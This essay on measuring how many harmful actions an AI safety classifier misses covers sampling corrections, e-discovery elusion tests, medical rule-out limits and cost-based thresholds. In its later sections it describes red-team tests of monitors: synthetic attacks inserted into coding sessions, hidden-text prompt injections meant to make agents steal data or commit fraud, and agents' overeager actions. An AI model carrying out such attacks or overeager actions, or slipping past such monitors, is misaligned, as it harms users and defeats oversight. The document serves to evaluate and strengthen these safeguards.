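Suppose the imaginary company wants to know how many harmful cases its classifier cleared last month. Its reviewers have already read all 10,000 flagged cases, and they now read a random 1% of the 990,000 cleared cases. Since 40 of the cleared cases are harmful, the sample of 9,900 will include 0.4 harmful cases on average. If the company simply adds up the harmful cases its reviewers found, the classifier appears to have flagged 160 out of 160.4, a sensitivity of about 99.8%, when its true sensitivity is 80%.

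Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when people check flagged cases more often than cleared ones, which leaves most of the misses unchecked.

### Weighting the checked cases

To correct the error, the company weights each checked case by 1 divided by its chance of being checked. Reviewers check every flagged case, so each one counts once. Each cleared case had a 1 in 100 chance of being checked, so each one in the sample counts 100 times. The 0.4 harmful cases in that sample become 40, and the sensitivity becomes 160 out of 200, or 80%.

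Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. In their version, the company finds the share of checked cleared cases that are harmful and applies it to all the cleared cases:

harmful cases cleared ≈ cleared cases × share of checked cleared cases that are harmful

Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, credit the weighting version to Alonzo and Pepe. The two versions give the same answer for a classifier that only flags or clears.

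The correction assumes that the decision to check a case depends only on whether the classifier flagged it. Suppose reviewers also check cleared cases when a user complains. Those cases are more likely to be harmful than other cleared cases, so multiplying them by 100 would greatly overstate the number of harmful cases cleared. If reviewers instead skip the longest transcripts, and harm is more common in those, the estimate will be too low. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that researchers can't test the assumption with the data they have, because it concerns the cases they didn't check. Unlike most medical researchers, a company can make the assumption true by using a random number generator to choose which cleared cases to check, provided that reviewers then read every case chosen.

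Reviewers should also judge flagged and cleared cases by the same reference standard. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of the elbow extension test, which clears patients with an injured elbow if they can straighten the arm. Patients who failed the test were meant to get an X-ray, while those who passed got a phone call a week or so later. The study treated the two checks as equivalent. But 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway, and when de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the results, the negative predictive value fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. Doctors may have X-rayed those 181 because they looked worse than the others who passed, in which case the correction overstates the misses. A company creates a similar problem if it combines human labels for flagged cases and a language model's labels for cleared cases in one table.

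### Why simple random sampling finds so little

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate still depends on very few misses, because a month's sample contains only 0.4 on average. About two-thirds of the time, the 9,900 sampled cleared cases will include no harmful ones, and the corrected sensitivity will be 100%. About a quarter of the time, they will include exactly one, which counts as 100, and the estimate will be 62%. With two, it will be 44%. The estimated number of misses is right on average over many months, but in any single month it is either far too low or far too high.

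Arifin and Yusof found a milder version of this problem in simulations. With 200 patients, about 20 of them ill, and a true sensitivity of 90%, the standard corrections were off by about six percentage points on average. With 1,000 patients, the error nearly disappeared.

One cleared case in 24,750 is harmful at the imaginary company. The chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include no harmful ones is therefore

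(1 − 1/24,750)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding even one miss, reviewers would have to label about 74,000 cases (*n*), more than seven times as many as they already read each month. Finding one miss in that sample would still give a poor estimate, because it would be consistent with anywhere from one to about 75 misses in the whole month.

A sample with no misses still sets an upper limit on how common they are. If a share *u* of the cleared cases is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *u* gives the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence:

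*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true share of harmful cases among those cleared were higher than *u*, fewer than one sample in 20 would contain none. For samples of more than about 30 cases, *u* is close to 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the sample size. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

Suppose the reviewers find nothing harmful in the 9,900 cleared cases they read. By the rule of three, the false omission rate is below 3 ÷ 9,900, or about 0.03%. Up to 300 of the 990,000 cleared cases could still be harmful, and with 300 misses the sensitivity would be 160 out of 460, or 35%. To show that there were no more than 40 misses, the company would need to read about 74,000 cleared cases and find nothing harmful.

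### Sampling by score band

The company can find more misses for the same effort by reading more of the cases that the classifier nearly flagged. It divides the cleared cases into bands by score, samples each band at a different rate, and weights each sampled case by the inverse of its band's rate. The table shows one way to divide 10,000 readings, along with an assumed distribution of the 40 misses.

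| Score band | Cleared cases | Harmful cases among them | Cases read | Each one counts as | Harmful cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 24 | 2,000 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 150 | 0.04 |

The reviewers would find about five harmful cases, compared with 0.4 in a simple random sample of the same size. The typical error in the estimated number of misses (its standard deviation) falls from 63 to 37. A simple random sample would need about 28,000 cases to do as well. The weights are essential because without them, five misses in 10,000 reviewed cases would give an estimate of about 500 misses for the month.

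The weakness of this design is that it relies on the classifier's own scores to find its mistakes. If all 40 misses were in the lowest band, the typical error would be 77, worse than with simple random sampling. This could easily happen with a classifier like auto mode's, whose typical miss is an action that it correctly identifies as dangerous but misclassifies as one the user agreed to. Such an action might get a very low score.

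For this reason, the company shouldn't stop sampling the lowest band just because it keeps finding nothing there. Even if 6,000 sampled cases from that band contain no misses, the whole band could still contain up to about 450. The company could also base its bands on something other than the score, such as whether a command deletes data or sends it to an outside address, and read more of the commands that could do serious damage.

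### Planted cases and purpose-built test sets

Testers can also give the classifier cases they already know to be harmful. The company might plant 300 of these in its live traffic and count how many the classifier clears, which gives a miss rate without searching through 990,000 cases.

The company has to make sure a planted case does no damage when the classifier clears it. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, described earlier, nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved the planted command. Auto mode missed 11% of the same commands. Because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, this result doesn't show how often auto mode misses subtler ones.

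Someone who bases planted cases on past incidents will include only the kinds of harm that somebody once noticed, and someone who invents them may make them more obvious than real ones. A language model might also detect from an unnatural detail that a planted case is a test. Weighting can't fix these problems because nobody knows how often a case like an invented one would occur in real traffic, whereas a case drawn at random from that traffic has a known chance of selection.

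A purpose-built test set has the same weakness, but it can more easily include many severe cases because it is run outside live traffic. The safety company Apollo Research tested a classifier for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Apollo then retested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

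Anthropic had used some of those attacks to improve the classifier, so the 7% may understate its miss rate on new attacks. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%. That is only slightly worse than 7%, which suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Apollo had disclosed. Anthropic warns that the attacks are more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted, and that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

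### Estimating the total from two detectors

A company that has a second way of finding harmful cases can use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many its classifier cleared. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks.

Suppose a different monitor runs over all 1,000,000 cases and finds 50 that people confirm are harmful. The classifier had flagged 40 of those 50. If the 50 are typical of all harmful cases, the classifier's sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and since it flagged 160 harmful cases in all, the total is

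160 × 50 ÷ 40 = 200

The company doesn't have to find the other 30 missed cases. But with only 50 cases from the second monitor, the sensitivity could be from about 66% to 90%.

The calculation assumes that the two detectors find cases independently, so that the second monitor is as likely to find a case the classifier missed as one it flagged. This is rarely true, because some harmful cases are obvious and others are well hidden. If both detectors find mainly obvious cases, the classifier will have flagged perhaps 48 of the second monitor's 50. The estimated total then drops to 167, and the company concludes that the classifier missed only seven cases and has a sensitivity of about 96%.

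Human reviewers can share blind spots too. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, studied barristers who reviewed documents in pairs for an Irish lawsuit. The members of each pair received the same briefing and often agreed with each other more than with the lawyers who checked their work. A second detector is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as restored backups or reports from the people affected. But if users mostly report harm that got past the classifier, the overlap will be too small and the estimated number of misses too high, whereas shared blind spots make that estimate too low.

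### The elusion test

Lawyers have argued for years about how to measure what a clearing process missed. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other side's requests, and there can be millions to search. With technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, and people read the ones most likely to be relevant and stop at some point. Lawyers call the unread documents the null set or discard pile.

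In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* defines the elusion rate as the share of that sample that is relevant. This is also called the false omission rate. The opposing party, however, wants to know the recall, which is the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

The sample sizes can make these estimates look more precise than they are. In a dispute between the companies O2COOL and Deal Genius, recorded in a court opinion on FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents that its search had excluded and found two that it should have handed over. That suggests about 490 missed documents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 1,780. The same elusion test result would put the search's recall between 85% and 99% if it had found 10,000 relevant documents, but between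 22% and 89% if it had found only 500.

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of the industry's claims, notes that vendors and pundits often describe a sample of about 2,400 documents as having a "margin of error of ±2%", which wrongly implies that the sample measures recall just as precisely. Two percent of Deal Genius's discard pile would be nearly 12,000 documents.

A stricter version of the test allows no relevant documents in the sample. In e-Discovery Team's blog post *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), a lawyer applies it to his own search of 699,082 documents. He had decided in advance to resume the search if a sample of the discarded documents contained even one that was highly relevant. He read 1,065 and found none. By the rule of three, a collection of 699,082 documents could still have contained nearly 2,000 highly relevant ones. A sample of 1,507 that he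 drew before the search had also contained none, so he could probably have passed the test by discarding everything at the start.

Herbert Roitblat, the information scientist who named elusion, defended the test in a comment that the post reproduces. He estimated a recall of about 28% by comparing the share of documents with any relevance before the search (two in 1,507) and after it (one in 1,065). He acknowledged that the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the data couldn't show that the search had removed any relevant documents. William Webber, another information scientist, warned that it is "very difficult to place a reassuring upper bound on a very rare event" by random sampling. The lawyer replied that courts ask for reasonable efforts, not certainty. Reasonable efforts may be enough to defend a search in court, but a developer who publishes a miss rate is making a claim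 about the rate itself.

### Misses outside the discard pile

Recent arguments about elusion have focused on documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected, which an elusion test can't find because they aren't in the discard pile. Douglas Forrest, who works for an e-discovery company, gives a hypothetical example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers read 1,000,000 documents, accept 250,000 as relevant and reject 750,000. The software discards another 4,000,000 unread, and an elusion test suggests that 80,000 of those are relevant. The estimated recall is 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%.

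Forrest then samples all three groups. In his example, 10% of the accepted documents are irrelevant and 40% of the rejected ones are relevant. That leaves 225,000 correctly accepted documents out of 605,000 relevant ones, a recall of 37%. A 40% error rate among rejected documents would be unusually high, but the two methods' estimates have also differed widely in real reviews. Forrest cites a 2024 study by Maura Grossman and four colleagues in which the elusion method put recall at 94%, 91% and 89%, while sampling all the groups gave 65%, 55% and 69%.

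Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a more recent example. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a study in which a team of 24 people, helped by ranking software, reviewed 45,004 documents from an opioid company's archive. A sample of the discarded documents contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection and marked 73 as relevant. The team had found 64% of those 73. With a sample that small, true recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 75%.

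The people who label an elusion sample may also be biased. Harbison and colleagues say that reviewers have an incentive to mark few of the sampled documents as relevant, because each one lowers the estimated recall. Reviewers may therefore define relevance more strictly than they did during the search. Harbison and colleagues found recall estimates from elusion tests "highly unreliable", and estimates from samples of every group considerably better, though still flawed. Two of them, Grossman and Gordon Cormack, developed a search tool that competed with the commercial product in their trial. Forrest has advised plaintiffs, who benefit when courts demand stricter checks. Despite these possible conflicts of interest, the software's own figure of 100% in the Redgrave study shows that the problem is real.

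Courts have differed on whether an elusion test is enough. Hunton describes one that accepted the test as reasonable and proportionate, while Forrest lists two recent cases, against Uber and against makers and sellers of insulin, in which judges required samples from all the groups. The test is attractive partly because sampling the whole collection to estimate recall takes a lot of reading when relevant documents are rare, as ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* points out.

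If reviewers wrongly dismiss harmful cases that the classifier flagged, a company that samples only the cleared cases will underestimate the classifier's sensitivity and overestimate that of the whole process. Suppose the imaginary company's reviewers confirmed 160 harmful cases and wrongly dismissed another 100, while the classifier cleared 40. Sampling only the cleared cases would give an estimated sensitivity of 160 out of 200, or 80%. The classifier actually flagged 260 of the 300 harmful cases, or 87%, but the whole process caught only 160, or 53%. To estimate both figures, the company needs to sample confirmed, dismissed and cleared cases, and it should mix the samples so that the people labelling them can't tell which group a case came from.

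*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) defends imperfect searches in another way, by estimating how likely the missed documents are to contain a topic that isn't in the documents the lawyers found. If the missed documents only repeat information in the found ones, missing them does little harm to the case. This argument helps a developer who wants to learn what kinds of mistake a classifier makes, because a few examples of each kind may be enough. It doesn't help with estimating the total damage, because a second deleted database is as bad for its owner as the first.

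### Rules for when to stop reading

Reviewers can read the cleared cases in order instead of sampling them, starting with those closest to the threshold and stopping when they think few harmful ones remain. Researchers have proposed many rules for when to stop. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) divides them into rules that estimate recall from a random sample, rules that change how the software selects documents so that recall is easier to estimate, and heuristics.

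A common heuristic is to stop reviewing when a batch contains hardly any relevant documents. This works only if the ranking is accurate throughout the list. Hypothetical classifier X, described earlier, gave ten harmful cases lower scores than any harmless one. A reviewer working down its list would read many batches with no harmful cases and stop long before reaching those ten.

Stopping rules based on a random sample can come with a guarantee. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) studies one such rule. Reviewers first label a random sample of all the cases to get a set of known harmful ones. They then work down the ordered list and stop once they have come across enough of the known cases. To be 95% confident of having found at least 80% of all harmful cases, they need to come across all 14 of a set of 14, 21 of 22, or 28 of 30.

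With a larger set, the reviewers don't have to read as far past the 80% target to be sure of reaching it. But at the imaginary company, finding 14 harmful cases would take reviewing about 70,000 randomly chosen cases, and finding 30 would take about 150,000. The method works much better for lawsuits in which perhaps one document in 20 is relevant than for traffic in which one case in 5,000 is harmful.

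Newer stopping rules give the user more control or change the goal. Bin-Hezam (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trains a single model that can stop at different recall targets and make different trade-offs between recall and the amount of reading. It did well against other methods on six standard document collections, but a learned rule can fail on traffic unlike its training data.

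*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) drops the recall target. Its methods, designed for people gathering medical studies of a diagnostic test, stop the search when the studies found so far contain enough information for a decision. This greatly reduced the reading, and in most of the reviews tested, the conclusion was consistent with the one from all the evidence. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) likewise criticizes existing rules because they count relevant documents without considering their content or the purpose of the search.

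A company could use this idea if it has already decided how many misses it would tolerate. Suppose it would withdraw the classifier if there were more than 100 misses a month. If the lower end of the confidence interval rises above 100 early in the sampling, the company can stop sampling and withdraw the classifier without knowing the exact number. To keep the classifier, it has to keep reading cases until the upper end falls below 100, which takes much longer when misses are rare. It also has to use intervals designed for repeated checking. Ordinary intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, so a company that recalculates them after every batch will eventually get a result it likes by chance.

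### How many harmful cases a test needs

A tester with a set of known harmful cases can apply the exact bound directly to the miss rate. If the classifier flags all 59 harmful cases in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%, because a classifier that missed 5% would pass that test slightly less than one time in 20. For a miss rate below 1%, the tester needs 299 harmful cases with no misses. The rule of three gives almost the same numbers, 60 and 300.

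If the classifier misses some cases, the bound is the highest miss rate at which so few misses would still have a 5% chance of occurring. The required number of harmful cases then goes up:

| Misses in the test | Harmful cases needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Harmful cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers are much smaller than the 74,000 above because they include only harmful cases. Adding harmless cases to the test set does not make the estimate of the miss rate more precise.

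The tester should decide on the number of cases before starting and report every attempt. A classifier that misses 5% of harmful cases has about a 5% chance of passing a 59-case test. If its developer tries ten times, with 59 new cases each time, the chance of passing at least once is about 39%. Reusing the same 59 cases after fixing the failures is even worse, because the developer already knows that the new version handles them.

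When Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real overeager actions, it missed 17% of them, which corresponds to nine actions. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30% by the Wilson method, a common approximation, and 8% to 30% by the exact binomial method. The true miss rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about one in 11 to nearly one in three.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for labelling errors. It is calculated as if Anthropic had drawn the 52 actions independently from all the overeager actions that matter, but someone had to notice each action before it could enter the set. Auto mode missed 5.7% of Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic data leaks. The interval for that rate is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but it describes only synthetic cases.

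### Repeated runs of the same scenario

A tester who is short of harmful cases may run each one several times. This produces more results, but they aren't independent.

In its August announcement, Anthropic reports a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which hidden text tried to take control of an agent, for example to steal data or commit fraud, and ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. If all 720 runs were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4% at 95% confidence. If only the 72 scenarios were independent, it would be below about 4%.

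Repeating a scenario may reveal little, because an agent that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If 3% of all possible scenarios contained an attack that always works, and the attacks in the rest never worked, running a scenario ten times would reveal no more than running it once. A tester who ran 72 random scenarios ten times each would then have about an 11% chance of seeing 720 failed attacks in a row, even though the true success rate was 3%.

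Most tests fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure how alike the runs of one scenario are with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. The 720 runs are then worth about

720 ÷ (1 + 9*r*)

independent ones. With *r* at 0.5, that is about 131, and the limit would be roughly 2.3%. When every attack fails, the results contain no information about *r*, so the limit of 4% is the safer one to report.

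The same problem affects results that aren't zero. In this test, attacks succeeded in 42 of 720 runs (5.83%) against OpenAI's Codex with Auto-review. Those 42 successes could have come from 42 different scenarios that each worked once, or from five scenarios that worked nearly every time. It isn't clear from the announcement which happened, and the uncertainty is much greater in the second case. Testers should therefore publish the results for each scenario. Repeated runs are still useful for finding attacks that work only occasionally, which matters if an attacker can keep trying.

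Neither limit applies to auto mode's miss rate, because the test counted successful attacks on the whole system. An attack had to get past the screening of incoming text, persuade the model to do something harmful and then get past the classifier. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded. At that rate, a classifier that approved everything would probably have let through no more than one or two attacks in 720 runs. The classifier can't have had many harmful actions to block, so the test provides almost no evidence about how many it would miss.

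The attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been, because Trajectory Labs had optimized them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the test. To measure a classifier's miss rate, a tester has to give it harmful actions directly, whether or not the latest model would attempt them. Apollo's method of inserting attacks into recorded sessions comes closer to that.

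## Setting the threshold for clearing

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful cases but gives reviewers more to read. The imaginary company has so far used only setting A, which flags 10,000 cases a month and misses 40 harmful ones. It could lower the threshold to setting B, which flags 50,000 cases, or to setting C, which flags 200,000.

| Setting | Cases flagged | Harmful cases caught | Harmful cases missed | Miss rate | Extra reviews per extra harmful case caught |
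|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 63 |
| B | 50,000 | 184 | 16 | 8% | 1,667 |
| C | 200,000 | 196 | 4 | 2% | 12,500 |
| Flag everything | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0 | 0% | 200,000 |

The last column compares each setting with the row above it, and setting A with clearing everything. Moving from A to B adds 40,000 reviews and catches 24 more harmful cases, or about 1,700 reviews for each additional case. Moving from B to C adds 150,000 reviews and catches only 12 more, or 12,500 reviews for each. Averaging over all the reviews at setting C would hide this difference. That average is only about 1,000 reviews per harmful case found, because most of the harmful cases were already among the first 10,000.

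A company can choose among these settings by deciding what miss rate it will tolerate, by weighing the harm from a miss against the effort of a review, or by using a statistical procedure that limits the miss rate.

### Fixing a tolerable miss rate

The simplest method is to decide before testing what share of harmful cases the classifier may miss, and then use the highest threshold that stays within that limit. If the company accepts missing 10%, it can use setting B. At 5% it needs setting C, and at 1% it needs a lower threshold than any of the three.

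Doctors have set limits like this for years, but usually as a share of the patients they clear, not of the patients who are ill. In *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013) surveyed clinicians about the acceptable rate of major cardiac events, such as heart attacks, among patients with chest pain soon after they are discharged from an emergency department. According to *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, most emergency physicians accept a rate below 1%.

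Some want a much lower miss rate. *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 126 people at a medical conference. Half would accept only 0.01% or 0.1%, and 31% were comfortable with the 1% to 2% that the American College of Emergency Physicians recommends. Only a small fraction of those attending answered, so the figures may not represent the profession. Samuels and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits makes doctors cautious. They also note that in one study, 58% of major adverse cardiac events were procedures to restore blood flow, not deaths or heart attacks. A doctor who imagines a death when answering may therefore choose too strict a limit.

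People may also set a limit without knowing how often the existing process fails. The Dutch general practitioners surveyed in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* wanted to miss only 0.1% to 1% of acute heart problems, although an earlier study of 298 Dutch patients had found a missed-diagnosis rate of 8.2%. They also thought emergency departments missed fewer than 0.5% of cardiac events, but the usual decision rules miss 0.7% to 1.7%.

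Limits for ruling out a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, also apply to the false omission rate, here called the failure rate. It is the share of cleared patients who turn out to have a clot. Bannelier, Kapfer and colleagues (2025), in *Failure rate of D-dimer testing in patients with high clinical probability*, consider a strategy safe if its failure rate is below 2%. They cite *Towards a tailored diagnostic standard for future diagnostic studies in pulmonary embolism* (Dronkers, van Der Hulle and colleagues, 2017), a statement from a committee of the International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis that lets the limit vary with prevalence.

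Prevalence can change the failure rate even when a test is just as good at finding clots. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022) combined data on 35,248 patients from 23 studies. One checklist had a failure rate of 1.1% among patients who came to an emergency department on their own, and 6.0% among those another doctor had referred. Its sensitivity was slightly higher in the referred patients, at 97.6% against 95.7%. But the checklist cleared a smaller share of the referred patients, and about 20% of them had a clot, compared with 7% of the others.

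Where harm is rare, the same effect makes a limit on the share of cleared cases that are harmful far too lenient. Even the strictest limit in the survey by Samuels and colleagues, 0.01%, would let the imaginary company miss about half of its 200 harmful cases. A company that takes a percentage from medicine therefore has to use the same denominator, and then check whether the limit still rules anything out.

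### One result, two denominators

The same number of misses can look acceptable as a share of cleared cases but worrying as a share of harmful ones. *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* (van Maanen, la Roi-Teeuw and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study, followed 748 patients whose general practitioners suspected a clot. The YEARS rule, which combines three warning signs with the D-dimer blood test, cleared 603 of them. Three of the cleared patients had a clot, a failure rate of 0.5%, well below the study's limit of 3%. But only 41 of the 748 patients had a clot, so the rule missed 7.3% of clots and would have failed a test that allowed it to miss at most 5%. The confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 79% to 98%.

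The rule raises the D-dimer limit from 500 to 1,000 ng/mL for patients with no warning signs, and all three misses were among the 134 cleared patients whose levels fell between those limits. Their failure rate was 2.2%, with a confidence interval reaching 6.9%. The other 469 cleared patients had no clots. The overall rate of 0.5% is therefore weak evidence about whether the higher limit is safe, because the lower limit would also have cleared most of these patients. A company considering a higher threshold should likewise examine the cases that only the new threshold would clear.

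Some researchers divide the misses by all the patients tested, which makes the failure rate smaller still. Bannelier and colleagues studied 651 patients at high risk of a clot. The D-dimer test would have cleared 70 of them, none of whom had a clot. Dividing zero misses by 70 gives a confidence interval from 0% to 6.5%, which is too wide to show that the failure rate is below 2%. Dividing by all 651 gives 0% to 0.6%, which looks conclusive. Bannelier and colleagues use the 70 for their main result, because the other 581 patients would have had a scan anyway.

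A safety target can also be compared with a rate that has the wrong denominator. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* cites an international survey in which most physicians wanted a level of safety above 99%. It compares that target with a sensitivity of 98.9% and a negative predictive value of 99.5%, and calls the result acceptable. Only the negative predictive value is above 99%, and it is the only relevant figure if the survey asked about discharged patients. The result also depends on which outcomes are counted. Among discharged patients, 0.5% had an event if only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures are counted, but 2.2% did under the study's own broader definition.

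The company should limit both the share of harmful cases that the classifier misses and the number it misses per month. At setting B, the classifier misses 16 of 200 harmful cases, or 8%. If the number of harmful cases doubled, the miss rate would still be 8%, but there would be 32 misses.

### Weighing a miss against a review

A fixed limit doesn't explain why 5% is acceptable and 6% isn't. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites an analysis by the physician Jeffrey Kline and his colleagues, who concluded that missing 2% of acute heart problems might be acceptable because further testing also harms patients. If more testing would do more harm than the misses it prevents, lowering the threshold makes patients worse off.

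The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out this reasoning as a formula in a well-known 1980 paper on when to test and treat. A doctor should treat once the probability of disease is above

harm of treating a healthy patient ÷ (harm of treating a healthy patient + benefit of treating an ill one)

For a clearing classifier, flagging takes the place of treatment. Suppose a harmful case does as much damage as *H* reviews cost. Flagging a harmless case wastes one review. Flagging a harmful case prevents damage worth *H* reviews but uses one, so the benefit is *H* − 1. The formula becomes 1 ÷ (1 + *H* − 1), or

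flag a case if its probability of being harmful is above 1 ÷ *H*

If a review costs $2 and a harmful case does $10,000 of damage on average, *H* is 5,000, and the company should review any case with more than a 0.02% chance of being harmful. Among the 40,000 cases that setting B flags and setting A clears, 24 are harmful, or 0.06%, so all 40,000 are worth reviewing. Among the 150,000 that only setting C flags, 12 are harmful, or 0.008%, which is below 0.02%, so the company should choose setting B.

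Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a measure called net benefit in 2006 that compares whole settings in this way. It counts the harmful cases caught and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

net benefit = harmful cases flagged − harmless cases flagged ÷ (*H* − 1)

Vickers and Elkin also divide by the total number of cases, but monthly totals are easier to read here. Clearing everything has a net benefit of zero.

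| Damage from a harmful case | A | B | C | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reviews | 150 | 134 | −4 | −801 |
| 5,000 reviews | 158 | 174 | 156 | 0 |
| 20,000 reviews | 160 | 182 | 186 | 150 |

If a harmful case is only as bad as the cost of 1,000 reviews, setting C is slightly worse than having no reviewers. The company doesn't need to know *H* precisely, because setting B is the best of these options for any value from about 1,700 to 12,500. It can calculate the net benefit over a range of plausible values and see whether the best setting changes.

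*H* should reflect the harmful cases near the threshold, which may differ from harmful cases in general. Suppose one of the 12 harmful cases that only setting C catches would destroy a production database. If preventing that damage is worth 500,000 reviews, it justifies the 150,000 extra reviews. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful case they read. If they recognize half, the number of extra reviews needed to catch each additional harmful case doubles, to about 3,300 at setting B and 25,000 at setting C. In auto mode, most false alarms delay the agent but don't require a review.

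### Inferring the costs from past decisions

Few people can say how many unnecessary examinations they would accept to find one cancer. Fan and colleagues use a figure that other researchers inferred from radiologists' behaviour. Those researchers assumed that experienced radiologists already strike the best balance between missed cancers and false alarms, and worked out the relative values that would make this true. For the United States, they calculated that correctly identifying a woman with cancer is worth 162 times as much as correctly identifying a woman without it. By the formula above, calling a woman back is then worthwhile if her chance of cancer is more than one in 163. Fan and colleagues estimated a value of 111 for Europe, where radiologists call back fewer women.

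They used these values to calculate expected utility, which, like net benefit, combines sensitivity and the false positive rate into one score. In the US study described earlier, radiologists working alone scored 0.850. With a device that cleared 19.3% of mammograms, the score was 0.851, a difference that could easily be chance. The score fell to 0.835 when the device cleared 30% and to 0.736 when it cleared 70%. Fan and colleagues found no threshold at which the device significantly improved on radiologists alone.

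The score includes cancers and false alarms but not the radiologists' time, and saving that time is the main reason to clear mammograms. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss of utility might be worth the saving. Their Norwegian data, in which radiologists found about 610 cancers per 100,000 mammograms, allow a rough estimate of the tradeoff. Clearing half the mammograms would have reduced the number found to about 580, or one missed cancer for every 1,700 mammograms that nobody had to read. Clearing another 20,000 would have missed about 50 more, or one for every 400. Someone still has to decide whether avoiding 1,700 readings justifies finding one cancer later.

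Inferring values from behaviour also assumes that the behaviour was right. Radiologists may call women back partly because they fear lawsuits. If the imaginary company has used setting A for a year, it may have done so only because its staff could read 10,000 cases a month. Its choice would then not show that it considers a harmful case less bad than 1,667 reviews.

### When a model knows the costs

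If the classifier is a language model, a developer might describe in the prompt how bad each kind of error would be and let the model decide what to clear. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) found in *When Policies Change Probabilities* that this can fail badly. They gave four AI code reviewers 720 patches, or proposed changes to a program. Each of the 360 reported problems had one patch that passed the program's tests and one that failed.

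The reviewers estimated how likely each patch was to fail and then accepted or rejected it. In one version of the prompt, accepting a bad patch was as bad as rejecting a good one, so the reviewer should reject a patch if its chance of failing was at least 50%. In another, it was ten times as bad, which lowered the cutoff to 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The estimates moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average between the two versions, although the patches were the same and only the decisions should have changed. For three of the four reviewers, this was clearly more than their estimates varied when they were given the same prompt twice. Mistral's reviewer often gave the cutoff itself as its estimate.

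With the 10-to-1 costs in the prompt, all four reviewers did worse than if they had rejected everything. Rejecting both patches for a problem has a cost of 1, because the good patch is lost. The reviewers' average costs ranged from 1.37 to 3.74 because they accepted too many bad patches. GPT-5.5 in Codex did worst, though it had given the most accurate estimates of the four when the prompt didn't mention costs.

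Kudum and colleagues also tested a design that withholds the error penalties from the models. A reviewer model estimates the risk, a second model gives its own score, and ordinary code combines the two and applies the cutoff. With equal penalties, this design accepted 58% to 68% of the patches and did better than rejecting everything. With the 10-to-1 penalties, it rejected every patch, as did simpler versions that used only one of the two models. This avoided the losses from bad patches but saved no work.

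The cause was partly weak scores and partly the test set. Half the patches were bad, and the 10-to-1 cost ratio justified accepting a group of patches only if fewer than one in 11 would fail. When the second model's score gave only a warning or an all-clear, 41% of the patches it cleared were bad. If only 1% of all patches were bad, the same ratio would justify accepting even those with a warning, since less than 2% of them would fail. On the imaginary company's traffic, where one case in 5,000 is harmful, it would justify clearing nearly everything. A cost ratio is therefore of little use to the company unless it also takes into account the prevalence of harmful cases in its own traffic.

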